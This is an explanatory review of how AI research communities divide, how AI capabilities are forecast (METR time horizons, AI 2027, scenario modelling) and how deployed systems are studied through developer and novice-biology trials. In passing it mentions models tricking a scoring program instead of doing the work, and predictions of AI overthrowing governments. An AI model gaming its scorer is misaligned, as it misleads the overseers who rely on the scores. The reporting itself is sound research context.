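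| Poor benchmarks | Fair and equitable outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Inadequate governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay robust and reliable |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive content | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system remains fair | Whether its performance drops |

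Both groups do some work on present systems. An auditor checking whether a bank's lending model has become unfair could use the same records as an engineer checking whether it has become inaccurate. The overlap is less obvious when one group studies a distant possibility, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

The two fields share problems but have little discussion with each other. The researchers had another language model, GPT-6 Luna, score every paper they could obtain in full on two four-point scales, one for how seriously the paper engages with the other field and one for how far it combines ideas from both. Of these papers, 95.4% scored low on both scales, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement". Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mention AI ethics.

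"Disengagement" is a misleading name for much of this separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score does not show intent. Most papers in any science leave out neighbouring fields. About a fifth of the disengaged papers are about robustness, often a narrow technical subject, and their writers may have had no reason to bring up ethics.

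The quarrel between the two fields that was prominent in the news in 2023 rarely appears in their research. Only 32 of about 3,500 papers set out to reject the other field's approach, though ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). Another 59 papers seriously tried to connect the two fields. These counts are rough because the model and the human checkers agreed only moderately at first, and their agreement improved after the humans read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores.

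When researchers in the two groups do argue with each other, it is often about how to make AI follow human values, which is also the subject that brings them together. Some researchers take a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, and ask whose preferences it should use. Others object that people's values conflict too much to combine into a single target.

### Research before and after release

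Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examine the division between forecasters and researchers of deployed systems more closely. They distinguish research on models before release, when developers can still train and test them in controlled conditions, from research on models after release, when they are part of products that people use. Their sample consists of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

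The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on two kinds of work done before a model's release, testing and alignment (training a model to behave as intended). Work on bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues report that only university researchers now pay attention to it. The team searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects that matter once people use a model, including medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation and invented facts. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of these.

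Company papers are also cited more often. In the full sample of generative AI papers, company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22, adjusted for how many authors worked at each institution. Companies' research choices are therefore likely to influence what other people study.

Strauss and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or attract regulators, so the people best placed to study such harm have a reason to avoid studying it. They point to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and argue that companies kept studying mostly theoretical risks while such cases accumulated.

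Commercial motives are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because universities have no chatbot to protect and yet the share of their papers on the high-stakes subjects was only two percentage points higher. Access to data probably explains much of the rest. Companies hold the records of what users asked, how the model replied and what went wrong, and outsiders can seldom see them. Because companies decide who gets access, commercial motives may be preventing outsiders' research as well as discouraging the companies' own. The 4% figure also counts only published work, and companies may know a good deal about their deployed models that they haven't published.

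Research before release also differs from forecasting, because a company that tests a finished model a month before launch learns about that model rather than the models of 2030. The gap that Strauss and colleagues document is mostly within the study of existing models, between how they perform in the laboratory and what happens when people use them.

Forecasters also struggle to get data. In Mother Jones, a sceptic of rapid AI self-improvement complained that METR's assessment was "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who takes that scenario very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. A doctor studying what patients ask chatbots and a forecaster studying how much chatbots speed up programmers both depend on the data companies choose to release.

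### Whether opinion is less divided

Co-authorship shows whom researchers work with but not what they believe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is almost certainly the survey that the news site Cybernews conducted online between 1 and 9 October. Its 103 respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Most were from Europe (43.7%), Asia (26.2%) or North America (21.4%).

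According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of respondents thought the development of frontier systems should slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, for a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% would keep the present pace. "Stopping" in Sandle's summary thus means a temporary pause, not a permanent ban.

The result is uncertain. Playtech doesn't report the response rate or the question's wording, so readers can't tell whether worried researchers were more likely to answer or whether different wording would have changed the result. Even if Cybernews had sampled at random, a survey of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below half.

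Earlier surveys found less support for slowing down. In 2023, about 35% of 2,778 researchers wanted slower development and a similar share wanted it faster, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Far more chose "much faster" than "much slower". Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which four in ten researchers said AI should not advance as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the figures do not establish a trend, though opinion may well have moved towards caution since then.

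In the Cybernews survey, respondents had to choose the greatest risk from AI in the next ten years, and 37.9% chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, such as economic disruption and the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misaligned systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Yet about 64% of the same respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

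If 66% chose misuse or effects on society as the greatest risk and 64% thought self-improving AI could plausibly endanger humanity, at least 30% did both. Those researchers don't fit into separate camps for people worried about AI's social harms and people worried about self-improving AI.

Other evidence suggests that few researchers focus on extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that 3% were concerned about an existential threat, though a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI in the future. Most were far more interested in AI's near- and medium-term effects on society. The share concerned about an existential threat was nearly the same in universities and companies, which makes it less likely that companies neglect deployed systems because their researchers are unusually afraid of extinction.

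The two groups therefore seem less divided in their opinions than in whom they write papers with, but nobody has compared opinions and co-authorship directly. Doing so would require a survey that also records what each respondent works on and with whom. The published accounts of the Cybernews survey do not compare answers across specialities, and with only 103 respondents, the groups would have been too small for much of a comparison.

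## How are AI capabilities forecast, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

AI forecasters mostly extend measured trends, survey experts, collect predictions on public forecasting platforms, or model how AI might speed up its own development. Few of the dates they forecast have arrived, so their track record is short. In the forecasts that can be checked, they have both overestimated and underestimated progress, and in 2026 they have mostly underestimated it.

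### Extending a trend

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, defining a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most people have some idea of what a two-hour task is, whereas a benchmark score of 70% means little to people who haven't seen the test.

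*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), rather than the arithmetic mean of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of the people who checked the task.

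The AI model then tries each task six times, with software that lets it use tools, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the time a human needs. One way to write it is

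P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the task's length for a human and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Take an imaginary model with *h* at two hours and *k* at 1. It would complete a one-hour task with a probability of 67% and a four-hour task with a probability of 33%. Its 80% time horizon would be only 30 minutes.

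A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

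Forecasters plot each new frontier model's horizon against its release date and extend the line. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 196 days for the trend since 2019.

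The choice of period greatly affects the projection. On the January figures, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The projected horizon a year later is 320 minutes doubled 365/d times, where d is the doubling time in days.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | about 91 hours |
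| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | about 37 hours |
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | about 19 hours |

These three projections come from the same data, but they range from about half of a 40-hour working week to more than two working weeks. For most of 2026, nobody could have used METR's tests to choose between them. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks, and even the slowest trend passes 16 hours within the year.

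METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour warning applied to the old tasks and may no longer hold. Some capabilities have kept improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which would put the projection for November 2026 at about 43 hours.

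### Asking people for dates

A survey needs less data. The organisers choose a group of experts, define a milestone such as human-level AI, and ask either for the year by which it is 50% likely or for its probability by a given year. They combine the answers, often by taking the median. The wording and the choice of experts can change the result, and experts on building AI aren't necessarily experts on predicting it.

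In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used surveys to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who designed the polls, and that only 31% of those asked replied to the more recent survey. People who choose to predict the date of human-level AI probably already find the idea plausible. On this view, the surveys partly measured the beliefs of a community that had discussed superintelligence for years, and gave those beliefs "an air of scientific credibility".

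Panels try to improve forecasts by asking the same people repeatedly and recording their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs panels of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions about world events. Its panels have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, an error that could be measured because the questions were specific enough to have answers. But a panel that underestimates benchmark scores may still be right about AI's effect on the economy, if high scores turn out to be a poor guide to useful work.

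Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone make forecasts. Each question comes with rules for deciding the answer. People enter probabilities or dates and revise them as news comes in, and the site combines the entries. Once the answer is known, the site can score each forecaster. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the most confident wrong forecasts get the worst scores.

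Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025–2026, while many professional forecasters eventually moved theirs earlier. Under Metaculus's peculiar definition, a single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, do well on a language comprehension test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play an old Atari game. The date may slip because nobody has tried to build or test one system that does all of this, even as AI becomes much better at programming. So the later date doesn't show that forecasters on Metaculus became less impressed with AI in general. Nobody can score the forecasts yet because the question is still open.

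### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at a similar rate. Scenario models are meant to represent what happens if AI itself starts doing AI research. Kwa's model, described earlier, is a small example, and the AI Futures Model, from Kokotajlo's group, is a more elaborate one.

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) is needed to reach that milestone. It originally based this estimate on the METR time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the model, as AI takes over more of the work, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and later milestones arrive sooner.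 Like Kwa, the forecasters run the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

The time-horizon step is weak, as Lifland and colleagues admitted in August 2026. Nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon would have to be for it to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Partly because of this cut, he moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, the AI Futures Project reported. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

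The November update shows how much such a model can depend on one new measurement. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

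They therefore discarded every simulated future that did not reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May excluded many of the fastest futures, which moved the median later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Discarding futures that don't match the evidence is reasonable if the model is basically right and only its inputs were uncertain. If the model omits something important, the few remaining futures may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict February's poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the inputs and structure of their model but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations therefore deserve more attention than the February date, though all of these methods would be less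 reliable if METR's estimate were wrong.

### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known result of this kind of modelling is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI companies fully automate programming and then use AI to automate the rest of AI research, so each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. Fully automated programming and superintelligence both arrive in 2027. The scenario assumes that enough of the research can happen inside AI companies that the rest of the economy doesn't slow it down.

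In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because it takes time to turn better methods into useful products and for those products to be widely adopted. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners had redesigned their buildings and ways of working, which took decades. A hospital can't adopt an AI system simply because it scores well on an exam, and developers of self-driving cars need experience on real roads, which is slow to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more of their working time supervising and controlling AI.

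*AI as Normal Technology*, often read as a correction to hype, also forecasts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. The forecast assumes that past technologies are a good guide to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, have earned some trust by exposing AI products that did not work, but that record doesn't show that their forecast is correct.

The two forecasts are compatible on many points. If AI companies automated their own research in 2027 but hospitals still took twenty years to change, each forecast would be partly right. The two teams have written a joint statement of what they agree on. They mainly disagree about whether AI research can accelerate far beyond the pace of change in the rest of the world.

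Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks that question into three links. A more capable AI has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more total research effort, and the effort has to produce a still more capable AI. Davidson, who studies how automation might accelerate AI progress, thinks METR's findings strongly support the first link. The second is less certain, because researchers need computing power to run experiments. If thousands of AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, adding more researchers won't help much.

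Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which Davidson takes as evidence against the severe early bottleneck some economists expected. It doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, which he always thought more likely. He therefore shortened his timelines a lot but became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. That seems right, because a company can automate its researchers and still find that each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

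METR's findings are weaker evidence against *AI as Normal Technology* than they may seem. AI companies build their own tools, know how they work and can try them without anyone's permission, so AI can spread more easily at these companies than almost anywhere else. Rapid adoption there is therefore little evidence that hospitals will adopt AI quickly. But the findings do weaken the argument that slow adoption elsewhere would hold back AI research.

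### Too fast in 2025, too slow in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 meant that reality had kept up with the scenario and 0.5 meant that it had moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary estimate in July, based on more data, raised the pace to about 0.75.

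Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and for publishing the result. But they graded themselves, and the result depends on how they averaged. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which were less favorable to them. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace.

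By November, AI seemed to have overtaken the *AI 2027* scenario on one measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the earlier grade, which covers how far AI had come by the end of 2025, while the speed-up concerns how much AI was helping researchers in the autumn of 2026.

It is less clear how much the speed-up should change anyone's mind. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. The clearest evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. He still considers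 the updates overdue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting faster progress for months. Yet he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, so someone can find METR's report unsurprising and still think the AI Futures Project has revised its forecast too far.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress within two years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached less than two and a half hours. He judged that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than in the past, without the large jumps he had thought possible. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and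 METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration either.

Another forecast failed even sooner. Researchers had measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out any reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

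METR's original trend has done better than these, though it too predicted somewhat slower progress than occurred. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the trend predicted that this would double to 220 minutes in seven months. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 288 minutes on the old set of tasks (the later figure was 320), which implies a doubling time of about five months. But in the same month, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, well below 220, and still called it "on-trend". The plausible range for that model ran from 75 to 350 minutes, more than two doublings, though a trend through many models can be informative even when each measurement is this uncertain.

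### Does a time horizon measure the ability to do real work?

Time horizons have a problem with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. People often take them to measure how much of a job AI can do, but METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored by a program, and few jobs consist of such tasks. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result.

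Naam's criticism of the forecasts, described earlier, is based on this gap. He reads them as implying that by 2027 AI will be able to do tasks that take people years. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents at the company completed only an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

METR's main reply is that the rate of improvement matters more than the level. When it looked at other kinds of work, it found horizons of very different lengths but similar exponential growth. If the horizon for real research were only an eighth as long as the horizon on METR's tests, the gap would be three doublings. That would delay a forecast by about nine months if horizons double every 89 days, or 19 months if they double every 196. This is a serious error for someone predicting events in 2027, but it wouldn't change a forecast from years away to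 decades away.

This reply works only if the gap stays about the same size. Naam says it is growing, because the 80% horizon for real tasks at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecasts. But four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, and Naam can be criticised for relying on a short series, as can the forecasters he criticises.

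METR's November update gives his view some support. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training them to choose a research direction is harder, because success may take months to show. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Anyone who expects AI to take over research has to explain how it will learn this kind of judgement, or why it doesn't need to.

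The human times are another source of error. METR treats each task's length as exact, even when only a few people attempted the task or none succeeded. In the pseudonymous blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR tested could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

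If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on the graph moves up or down but keeps its slope. The slope changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and as models' measured horizons came to depend on them, the horizons would grow too slowly.

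Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon means the same thing. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons may have grown quickly in the minutes range partly because the tasks got little harder. Forecasters shouldn't assume that later increases will be as easy as the first of these or as hard as the second, and only tests with more long tasks can show how hard they will be.

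Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to make and someone has to be paid to spend days on them. When a model fails few of the available tasks, there is little data to fix the position of the logistic curve, so a handful of results can change the estimated horizon a lot. The choice of tasks affects even estimates below 16 hours. When METR enlarged its set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. These shifts explain why the new trend was steeper than the old one, but the old tasks had already shown an acceleration, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, about half the long-run figure of seven months.

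METR had data from only six models when it first suggested that horizons had started doubling every three to five months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the later update. More models have since fallen near that faster trend line, so the early guess has held up reasonably well. Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole series, close to the January figures. The choice of starting year affects these averages more than small revisions do.

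METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola (a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date) to data on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best by far. It did not favour an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it saw no sign of levelling off. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, as METR acknowledges, and tiny differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data can therefore support a forecast for next year, but not a forecast of where the growth will stop.

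### Months, years and decades

People have long predicted the future by extending exponential curves. Fisher and Severini begin with Henry Adams, a historian who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly about computer chips. He accepted that every technology eventually levels off, but thought a new one would always take over and improve faster. He expected this to lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s.

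Sceptics have also used curves to make forecasts. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, argued that the supposed exponentials were the early parts of S-curves. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72%, though he called the prediction notional rather than strictly scientific. In the United States internet use is now around 92% and still rising. An S-curve was the right shape, since use can't exceed 100% of people, but knowing the shape did not tell Modis where the curve would flatten.

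Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely about history and philosophy, not technology. They also cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so that maintaining a given rate of progress takes more and more researchers. If so, AI might have to provide an enormous amount of labour just to keep progress from slowing down. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks transformation is inevitable, but less so for someone who only gives it a probability. Fisher and Severini sensibly distinguish the two positions, though they suspect that the probabilities are often partly based on a belief that transformation is inevitable.

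The historical argument is much stronger against a forecast for 2060 than against one for next year. Adams could not test his law within his lifetime, but a forecaster who predicts a time horizon for next November can be publicly shown wrong by the end of that year.

Only forecasts looking up to about a year ahead have much of a track record. That record includes METR's extrapolations, the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, Greenblatt's expectations and the August forecast that failed in November. People who extended measured trends usually got the direction right and the speed wrong. But some short-term forecasts can't be tested individually. In November, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that AI would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months, Mother Jones reported. Most people in AI safety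 think that is too soon. If neither happens by May, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that there was a reasonable chance. Forecasts like this can only be judged in large numbers, by checking whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

There is little evidence yet of how accurate forecasts are over two to five years. The Forecasting Research Institute has results for some benchmark questions, and *AI 2027* will be easier to judge by the end of 2027, but the dates forecast for the most important milestones have not arrived. Most of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments intervene and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, Lifland and colleagues could correctly say that their condition was not met, which makes the forecast hard to refute just when politicians are taking it most seriously.

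Nobody has a tested record of forecasting modern AI over decades. According to Fisher and Severini, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years for this reason. Older predictions of human-level machines failed, but the people who made them lacked measurements like today's, so their failure is only weak evidence about present methods. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change over decades is as untested as Kurzweil's forecast for the 2040s. But people can check some consequences of the forecast of slow change sooner, such as how quickly hospitals, law firms and factories change their practices once AI can do much of their work.

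## How are deployed systems studied, and what has been found?

Researchers who study deployed systems run trials, examine the records people leave when they work, and compare employment across occupations. A trial gives the best evidence that AI caused a result, but it usually covers few people and a narrow set of tasks. Work records cover far more people, but those people often chose whether to use AI, and eager users may differ from everyone else in other ways. Much of the research is about programmers, who adopted AI early and whose tools keep a detailed history of their work.

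### Trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When allowed AI, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

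Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Counting lines of code or finished changes can make AI look helpful when it isn't, because AI can write longer code than necessary or split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before each coin flip, so extra code could not count as extra work.

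The slowdown is easy to overinterpret. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them so well that AI probably had less to offer. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Because the study had so few participants, the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one. Their finding about perception may hold for longer, because people who had just done the work misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

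METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR also considers them unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out tasks with such large savings makes AI look less useful than it is.

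METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers did unrelated work while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long the task had taken. METR thinks AI probably did speed up these developers by early 2026, but it doesn't trust the size of its estimate. A 4% time saving corresponds to the uplift of about 1.04 mentioned earlier.

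METR could run a better trial, but each solution has a drawback. If it gave everyone the same tasks, developers couldn't hold back the ones AI does best, but the tasks would be less like their real work. If it had each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it, even more people might refuse to take part. As AI improves, researchers also have to pay for more and more hours of work by people who aren't using it.

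Surveys are a cheaper way to study deployed systems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The answers can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a day, which is a large speed-up, but might never have built it without AI.

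Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff, whose survey produced the uplift estimate of 4, overestimate their gains by counting tasks they would not have done without AI.

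### Novices in a laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. LLMs outperform experts on some written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes skills that people usually learn by watching and practising. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do this work.

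For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. The LLM group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and, towards the end, GPT-5, without the safety filters companies normally add. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

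Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. With only nine successes, the trial provides little information about the size of any effect. The results are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that LLMs would more than double the success rate, from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted a similar increase, from 12% to 27%.

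There were signs of a smaller benefit. The LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs make success on a typical similar task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

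The chat logs and surveys help explain these results. LLMs gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often chose the wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. LLM users ordered materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, yet 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. As the weeks passed, LLM users found the models less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

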